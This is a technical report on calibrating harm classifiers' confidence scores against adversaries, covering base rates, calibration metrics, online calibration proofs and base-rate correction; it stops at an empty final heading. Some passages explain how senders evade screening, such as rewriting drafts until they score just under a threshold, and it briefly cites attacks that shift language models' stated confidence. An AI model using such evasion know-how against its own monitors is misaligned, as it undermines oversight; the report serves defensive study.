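# Calibrated confidence and uncertainty scores for AI classifiers facing adversaries

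## What a confidence score is and what an adversary can change

A classifier assigns items to classes. The classifiers in this report sort messages, files or the outputs of other AI systems into harmful and benign, and most also give a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score can be the probability that the item is harmful or the probability that the verdict is right, and the two are easy to confuse. If a message has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, the verdict is "benign" and the confidence in that verdict is 0.8.

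Organisations use these scores because people can't read everything a classifier labels. An analyst with a few free hours and thousands of messages has to decide which verdicts to accept and which messages to open, and the score is often the main basis for that decision.

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, about 80% of the messages given a 0.8 probability of harm should turn out to be harmful. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reprints a 1920 table that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of those forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%. These forecasts were a little low, and a forecaster could have used the table to correct the next year's, since rain does not respond to forecasts.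 But people who send fraudulent emails respond to the filter, which causes much of the difficulty with confidence scores in security work.

### Ten thousand messages

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 messages a day for one analyst. It gives each message a harm score and flags every message whose score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a benign message that it flags, and a miss is a harmful message that it fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign messages flagged, the miss rate is the share of harmful messages not flagged, and the detection rate is the share of harmful messages flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

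Precision, the share of flags that are right, describes the analyst's work better than these rates do, because the analyst sees a queue of flags. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are harmful.

Take a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which sounds like a good classifier. If the base rate is 1%, then 100 of the 10,000 messages are harmful and 9,900 are benign. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful ones and 99 of the benign ones, so 90 flags out of 189 are right, or about 48%. Now let the base rate fall to 0.1%. Ten messages are harmful, the classifier flags nine of them, and it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones. Precision is now about 8%. The classifier is exactly as good as it was before. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

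precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by d and f while ignoring b. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to systems that monitor computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are of interest. Even a detector that catches all of these records needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its detection rate falls to 70%, 58% of its alarms are still real, but if it catches everything with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. That was a guess, and the intrusion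 rates were assumptions, as he acknowledges, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare harm.

It also holds for newer classifiers. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates their precision for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. One detector reaches 57%. An ensemble of detectors, with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high, reaches 13%, so nearly nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

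### Why an ordering is not enough

A score that isn't a probability can still be useful if harmful items tend to get higher scores than benign ones. The usual measure of this ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that this area equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

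AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this point about rank-based measures in general. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with 100 positive cases, first alongside 100 negatives and then alongside 1,900 negatives with the same distribution of scores. The ROC curve stays the same, while precision drops from 94.4% to 47.2%.

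Sometimes an analyst needs only the order of the scores. If the review budget, the number of items that people have time to check, is 200 messages a day, the analyst reviews the 200 highest-scoring messages. But the order doesn't show whether the 201st message, or any of the first 200, was worth reviewing. It also doesn't help the analyst choose between the top email and the top file when separate classifiers for emails and files feed the same queue. That choice requires scores that mean the same thing, and a probability of harm is the obvious common scale.

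Probabilities also turn the choice of threshold into a calculation. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the analyst opens the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, since the effort is wasted only when the message is benign. If the analyst leaves it, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Opening is the cheaper choice when

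(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the analyst should open some messages that are very probably harmless. Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card transaction even though it is probably legitimate.

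The rule treats correct decisions as free, although opening a harmful message takes time too. Elkan deals with this by requiring every outcome to be measured from the same baseline, so C_miss is the extra cost of missing a harmful message compared with catching it. If opening any message costs 1 unit and leaving a harmful one unread costs 21, C_miss is 20 and the threshold is again 1/21.

Under this rule, flags can be worth reviewing even when most of them are wrong. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 8% of flags are right, but the average flag is still worth opening if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the average flag stops being worth opening when fewer than about one message in 1,800 is harmful. Axelsson's officer, whose alarms are real 2% of the time, would be wrong to ignore them if a missed intrusion is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems plausible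 for a serious break-in. The rule does not account for whether anyone can stay attentive through so many false alarms.

The rule applies to each message, so it needs a p for each one, not just an average over flags. Suppose the score puts a message at 3% when messages like it are harmful 6% of the time. The analyst leaves it unopened, with an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 false alarms, when opening it would have had an expected loss of 0.94. *To do or not to do* (2021) states that a threshold based on losses requires calibrated probabilities and that scores that only rank cases are not enough.

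This is slightly too strict. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a score needs to be right only at the threshold, because the ordering is enough to decide anything clearly above or below it. An organisation can also do without probabilities by testing cut-offs on messages whose true class it knows and keeping the one whose errors do the least harm overall. Elkan recommends much the same for naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models that tend to rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the search has to be repeated whenever the harm from each kind of error or the mix of classes changes, whereas calibrated scores need only a new threshold. This is a considerable drawback when an adversary is changing the mix on purpose.

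### Calibration and how to measure it

In symbols, a harm score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(item is harmful | score = s) = s.

Confidence in the verdict is calibrated if P(verdict is right | confidence = c) = c. This is a different requirement from calibration of the harm score, even with two classes. For example, a classifier might give 100 messages a harm score of 0.8, of which 70 are harmful, and another 100 a harm score of 0.2, of which 10 are harmful. It flags the first group and not the second, with a confidence of 0.8 in every verdict. Of the 200 verdicts, 70 + 90 = 160 are right, which is exactly 80%, so the confidence is calibrated. But an analyst who opens only the flagged messages will find that 70% of them are harmful, not 80%. The confidence is too high for flagged messages and too low for unflagged ones, and the two errors cancel. A published calibration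 figure is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know whether it describes the harm score or confidence in the verdict.

Calibration is a property of groups. A single message is harmful or it isn't, and a score of 0.7 for it cannot be shown right or wrong by that one case. So the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), first sorts items into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b it takes the gap between the share of verdicts that are right and the mean confidence, and then averages the gaps with each bin's share of the items as its weight:

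ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the items, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The same calculation works for harm scores, with the share of harmful items in place of accuracy.

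ECE is popular because it is easy to compute and to picture, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), a survey of 82 metrics, lists seven faults in it. Some matter little in practice. For example, the choice of bins can change the result, but in *Fusion Under Component Failure* the ECE of one image detector rose only from 0.042 to 0.048 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50. Two others are more serious when screening for rare harms.

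Expected calibration error (ECE) measures absolute differences, so it can hide large relative errors when harmful messages are rare. If a classifier gives every message a harm score of 0.001 and 1% of them are harmful, its scores are too low by a factor of ten, but its ECE is only 0.009, which looks excellent. Measured ECE also falls as the sample grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. An evaluator who compares 200 attack messages with 20,000 ordinary ones will therefore see a higher ECE on the attack messages even if the classifier is equally well calibrated on both.

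Averaging over all messages also hides small numbers of serious errors. If an adversary gets the scores of 20 harmful messages down to near zero in a day's traffic of 10,000, those messages add at most 20/10,000, or 0.002, to that day's ECE, even though they may be the only messages that mattered.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. In the example of 200 verdicts, each right verdict at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, which averages 0.25 over that group. The group at 0.6 averages 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.245. If the classifier had stated 0.7 instead of 0.9, the score would have been 0.225. The difference of 0.02 is due to miscalibration, and it equals the square of the 0.20 gap, 0.04, times the half of the verdicts affected.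 The remaining 0.225 reflects how well the classifier's scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and changing the probabilities stated for the two groups cannot reduce it.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. This takes one line to check. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is

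p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is smallest when r = p. Plain absolute error lacks the property: under it, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1. Properness removes the forecaster's reason to shade the numbers, and this is why developers train and correct classifiers with such rules. It has no bearing on the incentives of whoever writes the messages.

None of these measures is safe to rely on alone. The simplest proof is a classifier that gives every item the base rate. With a 1% base rate, it gives each of the 10,000 messages a harm score of 0.01. Exactly 1% of the messages are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help in choosing which messages to read. The table compares it with the earlier classifier (90% detection, 1% false alarms), once using that classifier's bare verdicts as scores and once using the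 true frequencies. Ties count as half in the AUROC, and the last column applies the 4.8% threshold.

| Harm score given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Harmful messages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every message | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0 of 100 |
| 100% for flagged messages, 0% for the rest | 0.0109 | 0.0109 | 0.945 | 90 of 100 |
| 48% for flagged messages, 0.1% for the rest | 0 | 0.0057 | 0.945 | 90 of 100 |

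The useless scorer finds none of the harm, yet it beats the bare verdicts on both ECE and the Brier score. AUROC distinguishes these two but not the second row from the third. That distinction would matter to an analyst who weighs errors differently. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and only the scores in the third row show that the flags fall just short of it. Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting calibration error together with a proper scoring rule. For rare harms, an evaluator also needs a measure of ranking.

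### Four powers

Everything so far assumes that tomorrow's messages resemble the ones used to check the score. Developers can repair a miscalibrated score after training, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number, but they fit that number to past messages too. An adversary may be able to break the resemblance in four ways. The distinction matters because proofs and experiments on the subject usually assume that the adversary can use only one of them.

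An adversary's most drastic power is to choose the outcomes. Suppose a score predicts, from an account's history, whether its next message will be fraudulent. The account's owner decides that, and can behave well for months while the score settles at a low value. The score may not stay calibrated, because the owner also produced the past outcomes and is free to produce different ones. Mathematicians have studied this as a repeated game between a forecaster and an opponent. An early result from 1985, which *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) credits to Oakes and to Dawid, shows that if the forecaster follows a fixed rule without randomness, an opponent who adapts can make the total calibration error grow in proportion to the number of forecasts.

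More often, the adversary alters the input while the outcome stays fixed. The sender of a fraudulent message rewords it, adds harmless padding or changes a few characters, but it is still a fraud. The scores matched the frequency of fraud in messages as people ordinarily wrote them, so among reworded messages that score 0.02, more than 2% may be frauds. Scores can also become unreliable when the verdict doesn't change. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) made confidence scores badly unreliable by altering images imperceptibly, without changing any verdict. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks can also shift the confidence that language models state in words.

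An adversary can also change how many messages they send without altering any of them, which takes no technical skill. In the running example, flags are right 48% of the time at a base rate of 1%. The same flags are right 8% of the time if the senders go quiet and the base rate falls to 0.1%, and 91% of the time if they launch a campaign and it rises to 10%. Scores that were calibrated before the change may no longer be, because a probability of harm has the old base rate built into it. In one respect, this is the mildest of the four powers. As long as harmful messages look like earlier harmful messages and benign ones like earlier benign ones, the scores rank messages as well as before, and anyone who knows the new base rate can use Elkan's formula to convert the old probability into the new one. An attacker who also rewrites the messages breaks the condition that they look like earlier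 ones, and one who starts without warning makes the new base rate hard to know.

The last power is to see the score, or its effects, before acting. A sender who can run drafts through the classifier can keep rewriting them until one passes. Suppose 500 messages a month used to score 0.04 and 20 of them were harmful, so the score was calibrated. The sender learns that the threshold is 4.8% and rewrites 30 fraudulent messages until they also score 0.04. Now 50 of the 530 messages with that score are harmful, or 9.4%, so the analyst should open all of them but opens none. Calibration on past messages may not hold here because the score now affects which messages are sent.

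*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. People adapting to a classifier are a special case. The effect doesn't require ill will. In the paper's opening example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain on new data each time people adapt. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the population reacts only mildly to changes in the model and the training objective is smooth and strongly convex. The resulting model is calibrated to the outcomes that follow from its own use. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge, and a sender who rewrites every draft until it passes the classifier does not meet the first condition.

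## Proofs about forecasting when an adversary controls the outcomes

Some forecasting methods stay calibrated whatever outcomes an adversary chooses. This approach is more ambitious than retraining, but its guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

The proofs concern a repeated game. In each of T rounds a forecaster states a probability p and an adversary picks an outcome y, either 1 or 0. Each then sees what the other did, and both can use the whole history in later rounds. In the example of the account owner, the forecaster is the program that predicts fraud, and the owner picks 1 for a fraud or 0 for a harmless message. For each value p that the forecaster has used, let n(p) be the number of rounds with that forecast and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the outcome was 1. The calibration error adds up the mismatches:

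calibration error = Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|.

Dividing this by T gives the ECE with a separate bin for every forecast value. The forecaster succeeds if this ECE shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

### Why a predictable forecaster loses

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), studied calibration for forecasts made one at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast. He considered a forecaster whose forecasts all come from a single probability distribution over possible futures, updated as outcomes arrive. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, even on a selected subset of the forecasts, as long as the selection of each one doesn't depend on its outcome. Dawid found this troubling, because no realistic forecaster is so sure, and one who corrects for a bad record is no longer following the original distribution. He doubted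 that any distribution could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, but he did not rule it out.

Oakes's note *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) rules out any guarantee of exact calibration, using an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast x. The chance is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is higher. No forecast equals the chance of rain that it produces, so none can match the long-run frequency. The mismatch can be small, however. A forecaster who always states 0.51 is off by only 0.02. Under a harsher rule, the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. This rule appears in Dawid's published comment on the note and in Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013).

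Suppose the forecaster is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same forecast. An adversary who knows the method can work out the next forecast and apply the rule. Whenever the forecast p is below 0.5, the outcome is 1, so m(p) = n(p) and this value adds (1 − p) × n(p) to the error, which is more than n(p)/2. Whenever p is 0.5 or more, the outcome is 0, and this value adds p × n(p), which is at least n(p)/2. The errors at a given value all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. The n(p) add up to T, so the total error is at least T/2.

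A forecaster who states 0.5 in every round has an error of at most T/2 against any opponent. So in this game, no deterministic method has a better guarantee than this one, which ignores the evidence.

Belot shows that calibration failure is also typical in one mathematical sense. For any deterministic forecaster, the outcome sequences on which it is calibrated form a "meagre" set, which topologists regard as negligible. But a meagre set can have probability 1. For example, a forecaster who always states 0.5 is almost certain to be calibrated on tosses of a fair coin, so failure would almost certainly require outcomes from another source, such as an adversary.

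### Hedging between two forecasts

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the average calibration error as close to zero as desired. The adversary may know the method, and therefore how likely each forecast is, but must choose the outcome without seeing which forecast is drawn.

The reason is easiest to see if the adversary has to go first. In a short proof in *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) have the adversary announce a plan that includes the probability of a 1 after every possible history. The forecaster rounds that probability to the nearest point on a grid, such as the nearest tenth. When the forecast is 0.4, the true chance is between 0.35 and 0.45, so roughly 40% of those rounds turn out to be 1s. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the announcement is unnecessary. In a finite game between two players with opposed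 interests, a player who can randomize can do as well on average without hearing the opponent's plan as after hearing it. A suitable randomized forecasting method must therefore exist, although this proof doesn't construct one.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a method simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and keeps a running gap for each:

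G(x) = m(x) − x × n(x).

This is the number of harmful messages that arrived when the forecast was x, minus the number expected. Let S be the sum of the squared gaps. If S stays small compared with T², the average calibration error is small too. When the forecaster states c and the outcome is y, only the gap at c changes, to G(c) + y − c, so

change in S = 2 × G(c) × (y − c) + (y − c)².

The last term is never more than 1. Over the whole game it adds at most T, which is negligible next to T², so the forecaster only has to control the term before it. If some value c has a gap of zero, stating c makes that term zero for either outcome. Otherwise the gap at 0 must be positive, because outcomes can't fall below a forecast of 0, and the gap at 1 must be negative. Somewhere in between are two neighbouring values, c1 and c2, with a positive gap at c1 and a negative one at c2. The forecaster states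 c1 with probability q and c2 with probability 1 − q, choosing q so that

q × G(c1) + (1 − q) × G(c2) = 0.

Suppose the forecaster uses a grid of tenths and has stated 0.3 for twenty messages, nine of which were harmful. Six were expected, so the gap is +3. It has also stated 0.4 for ten messages, three of which were harmful. Four were expected, so the gap is −1. The equation then gives q = 1/4.

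| Forecast drawn | Chance | Change in S if harmful | Change in S if benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/4 | +4.69 | −1.71 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | −0.84 | +0.96 |
| Average over the draw | | +0.54 | +0.29 |

A harmful message makes the record worse if the draw is 0.3, which already has too many harmful messages, and better if the draw is 0.4. The adversary has to choose between a harmful and a harmless message without knowing the draw, and gains little from either choice. The term that matters averages 0.15 in both cases, and the remaining squared term doesn't affect the argument. In general, the term that matters averages 2 × q × G(c1) × (c2 − c1), so a finer grid makes it smaller.

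Foster and Hart set the odds with average gaps, G(x)/n(x), instead of totals to get their sharpest result. In the example, the average gaps are 0.15 and −0.10, and the chances become 0.4 and 0.6. They prove that the average calibration error is then at most 1/(2N) in the long run, which is 0.05 for a grid of tenths. No method on the same grid can guarantee a smaller error, because harmful messages could arrive at random at a rate of 1/(2N), which is halfway between two grid points.

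Very little of the forecast is random. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) already mixed only two adjacent forecasts, and Foster remarks that the randomization hides just the last digit. Foster and Hart's procedure doesn't use the message, only the record of its own forecasts and their outcomes, and it makes new errors tend to cancel old ones. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it improves the past record without predicting anything.

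### When the adversary sees the score first

An adversary who sees the draw before choosing can pick the worse cell in each row of the table. If it sends a harmful message after 0.3 and a benign one after 0.4, S rises by 1.89 on average, compared with at most 0.54 when the draw is hidden. Over a whole game, the forecaster does as badly as a deterministic one. The proof of the T/2 bound requires only that the outcome depend on the stated number, so it applies however the forecaster chose that number.

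Foster and Hart call a setting "leaky" if the forecast becomes known before the adversary acts. A leak reveals nothing new about a deterministic forecaster, which can still satisfy a weaker property called continuous calibration. Ordinary calibration scores forecasts of 0.699 and 0.700 separately. Continuous calibration divides each error among nearby bins, in shares that change gradually with the forecast. With bins at the tenths, a forecast of 0.375 could count one quarter towards the bin at 0.3 and three quarters towards the bin at 0.4. In the example, the weighted gaps cancel at this forecast, since 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0, so the deterministic forecaster states 0.375. S then rises by 0.24 if the message is harmful and by 0.09 if it is benign, so an adversary who sees the forecast in advance can't make S rise by more than 0.24.

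An analyst with a sharp threshold can still lose badly under this weaker guarantee. Suppose the account's owner commits fraud only when the score is below 4.8%, the threshold at which the analyst starts opening messages. A continuously calibrated forecaster's scores will end up hovering around 4.8%, and about one message in 21 will be a fraud, which matches the scores. But all the frauds will score just under the threshold, so the analyst will open only harmless messages. Foster and Hart recommend responding gradually, for example by opening messages near the threshold with a probability that rises smoothly with the score. This adds little expected loss, because at the threshold opening a message and leaving it have the same expected loss. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, instead let the forecaster state an interval rather than a single number.

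This affects when an organisation can safely publish a classifier's scores. In the game, publishing a score after the outcome is fixed is harmless, because the adversary sees all past forecasts anyway. Letting an account owner query the score repeatedly is also harmless if each query gives a fresh random draw, since the draws reveal only the probabilities of the possible scores. The guarantee fails if the owner learns the score that will be recorded and can still decide what to do. This can happen when a service shows users their current risk score or lets them infer it from a warning or a sending limit. Randomizing the score won't help such a service, which would do better with a deterministic method and reviewers who don't apply a sharp cut-off.

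### How fast the error shrinks

Foster and Vohra (1998) gave the classical guarantee for a randomized forecaster, a calibration error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. For a million rounds, or 100 days at 10,000 messages a day, that is 10,000, ignoring constant factors as in most of the figures below. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains one way to get this exponent. If the forecaster rounds its forecasts to a grid of m values, rounding adds an error of about T/m, and keeping the records for all m values in balance leaves an error of about √(mT). A finer grid reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal at m = T^(1/3), which is 100 values for a million rounds, and each is then 10,000.

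Nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. Then *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) linked the problem to a game played with plus and minus signs on a row of cells. Each cell stands for a range of forecast values. A plus marks a leftover excess of harmful messages, and a minus marks a shortfall. The forecaster can sometimes reduce these. For example, if past forecasts of 0.6 have an excess of harmful messages and the current chance of harm is 0.3, forecasting 0.6 now will tend to reduce the excess. The fewer signs a good player leaves on the board, the smaller the calibration error. The paper proved that the exponent is below 2/3 but did not calculate it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) obtained an exponent of 0.662942288 with a better strategy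 for the sign game and a tighter link to calibration. For a million rounds, this reduces the error from 10,000 to about 9,500.

Both proofs rely on the minimax theorem, so they show that a forecaster exists without giving a practical way to run it. In July 2026, Zhang published an algorithm that also has an exponent below 2/3. Its running time is polynomial, about T^(7/2) × log T, but that is still about 2 × 10^22 steps for a million rounds. Foster and Hart's procedure only has to check one gap per grid value in each round, so the recent progress on the exponent has changed very little for anyone building a system.

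Dagan and colleagues prove that some adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389 on any forecaster, or about 1,800 in a million rounds. This adversary can choose the whole sequence of outcomes beforehand, without seeing any forecasts. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288, but its exact value is still unknown.

The exponent for smooth calibration error is known to be 1/2. Like continuous calibration, this measure treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. It is the largest value of Σ f(p) × (y − p), summed over the rounds, across all weighting functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. An earlier forecaster had achieved an error of order √T, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* proved in November 2026 that no forecaster can guarantee a better rate.

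The adversary in the proof tilts a coin towards whichever outcome has occurred more often than forecast. A fair coin wouldn't be enough, because the forecaster could offset past errors by slightly adjusting later forecasts. With the tilted coin, if there have been too many 1s, 1s become more likely, and the forecaster can restore the balance only by overstating forecasts that should already be high, which the measure also counts as miscalibration. If the accumulated error still reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats one outcome to the end so that the error can't shrink.

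| Kind of calibration error | What the proof establishes | Growth | In 1,000,000 rounds | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, deterministic forecaster | Adversary can force at least this | T/2 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary, randomized forecaster | Classical guarantee | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary, randomized forecaster | Guarantee of October 2026 | T^0.662942288 | 9,500 | 0.0095 |
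| Ordinary, randomized forecaster | Adversary can force this | T^0.54389 | 1,800 | 0.0018 |
| Smooth | Guarantee and limit match | √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The November paper cites a smooth guarantee with explicit constants for a deterministic forecaster. On any sequence of T outcomes, its forecasts are within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated set. Over a million rounds, making them perfectly calibrated would mean changing each forecast by at most about 0.002 on average. The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

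An error of 0.01 per round isn't small when harm is rare. If 1% of a million messages are harmful, a program that scores every message 0 has a total calibration error of exactly 10,000. Ignoring constants, the classical guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a forecaster that never predicts harm. It rules one out only in much longer games. After 100 million messages, a million of them harmful, the guarantee allows an error of about 215,000, while the program's error would be a million.

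### What the theorems leave out

All these methods need the true outcome after every round, and Dawid's version of the problem also assumes this feedback. If an analyst labels only the messages scored above 4.8%, the gap for a forecast of 2% never changes, and an owner who commits fraud at that score can continue indefinitely. Labels often arrive late or not at all, and the proofs don't cover those cases.

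Calibration also measures only average agreement between forecasts and outcomes over the whole game. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a period with rain every day in the first half and none in the second. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated. The same would be true of a classifier that gave 0.5 to every message from an account that sent 500 frauds and then 500 harmless messages, though the two halves would need quite different treatment. Randomized forecasters can meet stricter tests. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra describe rules that select rounds based on what has happened so far, such as "every round after two harmful messages". For any list of such rules, even an infinite one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some randomized forecaster is calibrated on the rounds that each rule selects, whatever the outcomes.

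But passing such tests doesn't require any knowledge of the subject. The survey also presents a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of rounds. If forecasters who know the true probabilities pass such a test at least 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every sequence of outcomes. A program's good calibration record over many rounds is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish fraud from ordinary mail.

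The theorems do not address ranking quality. Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters on outcomes that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The first always states 0.5, which is the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.5. The second alternates between 0 and 1 and is both calibrated and always right. The third states 0.1 before each 0 and 0.9 before each 1. It fails the calibration test because it is off by 0.1 every time, but if 1 marks a harmful message, it ranks every harmful message above every benign one. An analyst who can review only some of the messages would much prefer the third forecaster to the first.

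Developers could add ranking by running the hedging procedure on top of a classifier. They might divide the classifier's raw scores into ten bands and keep separate records for each, and the calibration argument would still hold within every band. The error bound would rise to 10 × (T/10)^(2/3), about 2.2 times the classical bound. But the ranking would have to come from the classifier, and an adversary who controls the outcomes can spread frauds evenly across the bands, so that the forecasts in all ten settle near the same base rate.

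## Proofs about altered inputs and shifted base rates

Unlike the account owner, who can choose outcomes, most senders control only the wording and number of their messages. Proofs about these weaker powers can give stronger guarantees, but each assumes a limit on what the adversary changes.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose that only the number of harmful messages changes. Bayes' rule then gives an exact correction, which is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Among messages with score s,

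odds of harm = (share of harmful messages scoring s / share of benign messages scoring s) × b / (1 − b),

where b is the base rate. The first factor depends on what each class of message looks like to the classifier and not on how many there are. If it stays the same while the base rate moves from b to b′, a calibrated score s becomes s′, with

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

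The correction can be large, because developers often train on roughly equal numbers of each class. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that many medical scores come from training data that is deliberately more balanced than the patients they are used on. For example, a harm score of 0.9 calibrated at a base rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the base odds are 1/99 instead of 1, so the odds of harm become 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, about 8%.

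The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the messages keep their order. An analyst can therefore move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. The 4.8% threshold from the running example has odds of 1 to 20. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 4.95 to 1, so the analyst should open messages with an uncorrected score above 83%.

Either way, the analyst needs to know the new base rate. If the detection rate d and false-alarm rate f are still what they were, the share of messages flagged is enough to estimate it:

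b′ = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

In the running example, 189 flags in 10,000 messages give (0.0189 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 1%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes a fuller method that uses the whole distribution of scores and a calibration curve fitted to a labelled sample.

The correction and this estimate both assume that messages within each class look the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in base rates alone "prior probability shift". The assumption is reasonable for many diseases, since symptoms don't change when more people are ill. Spammers break it, for instance by swapping suspicious words for synonyms, as *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes.

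Suppose the senders double their output to 200 harmful messages a day and reword enough of them to halve the detection rate to 45%. The table compares the two days.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Benign messages flagged | 99 | 98 |
| Precision of flags | 48% | 48% |
| Estimated base rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful messages not flagged | 10 | 110 |
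| Share of unflagged messages that are harmful | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The number of flags and their precision have hardly changed, so the analyst sees no reason to correct anything. But an unflagged message is now 11 times as likely to be harmful as its score implies. The analyst could find this out by reading a random sample of 300 unflagged messages. About three would now be harmful, whereas before there would usually have been none.

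According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), adversarial drift in fraud detection occurs in the fraudulent class, so the false-alarm rate measured on legitimate cases may stay accurate even when the detection rate doesn't. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) provides a formal model for such cases. An attacker can change the base rate and the contents of each class, but samples that the attacker doesn't touch keep their old distribution. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because some changes can't be detected from the inputs alone. In an extreme case from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the inputs stay exactly the same while all their labels flip.

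### Certificates for small changes

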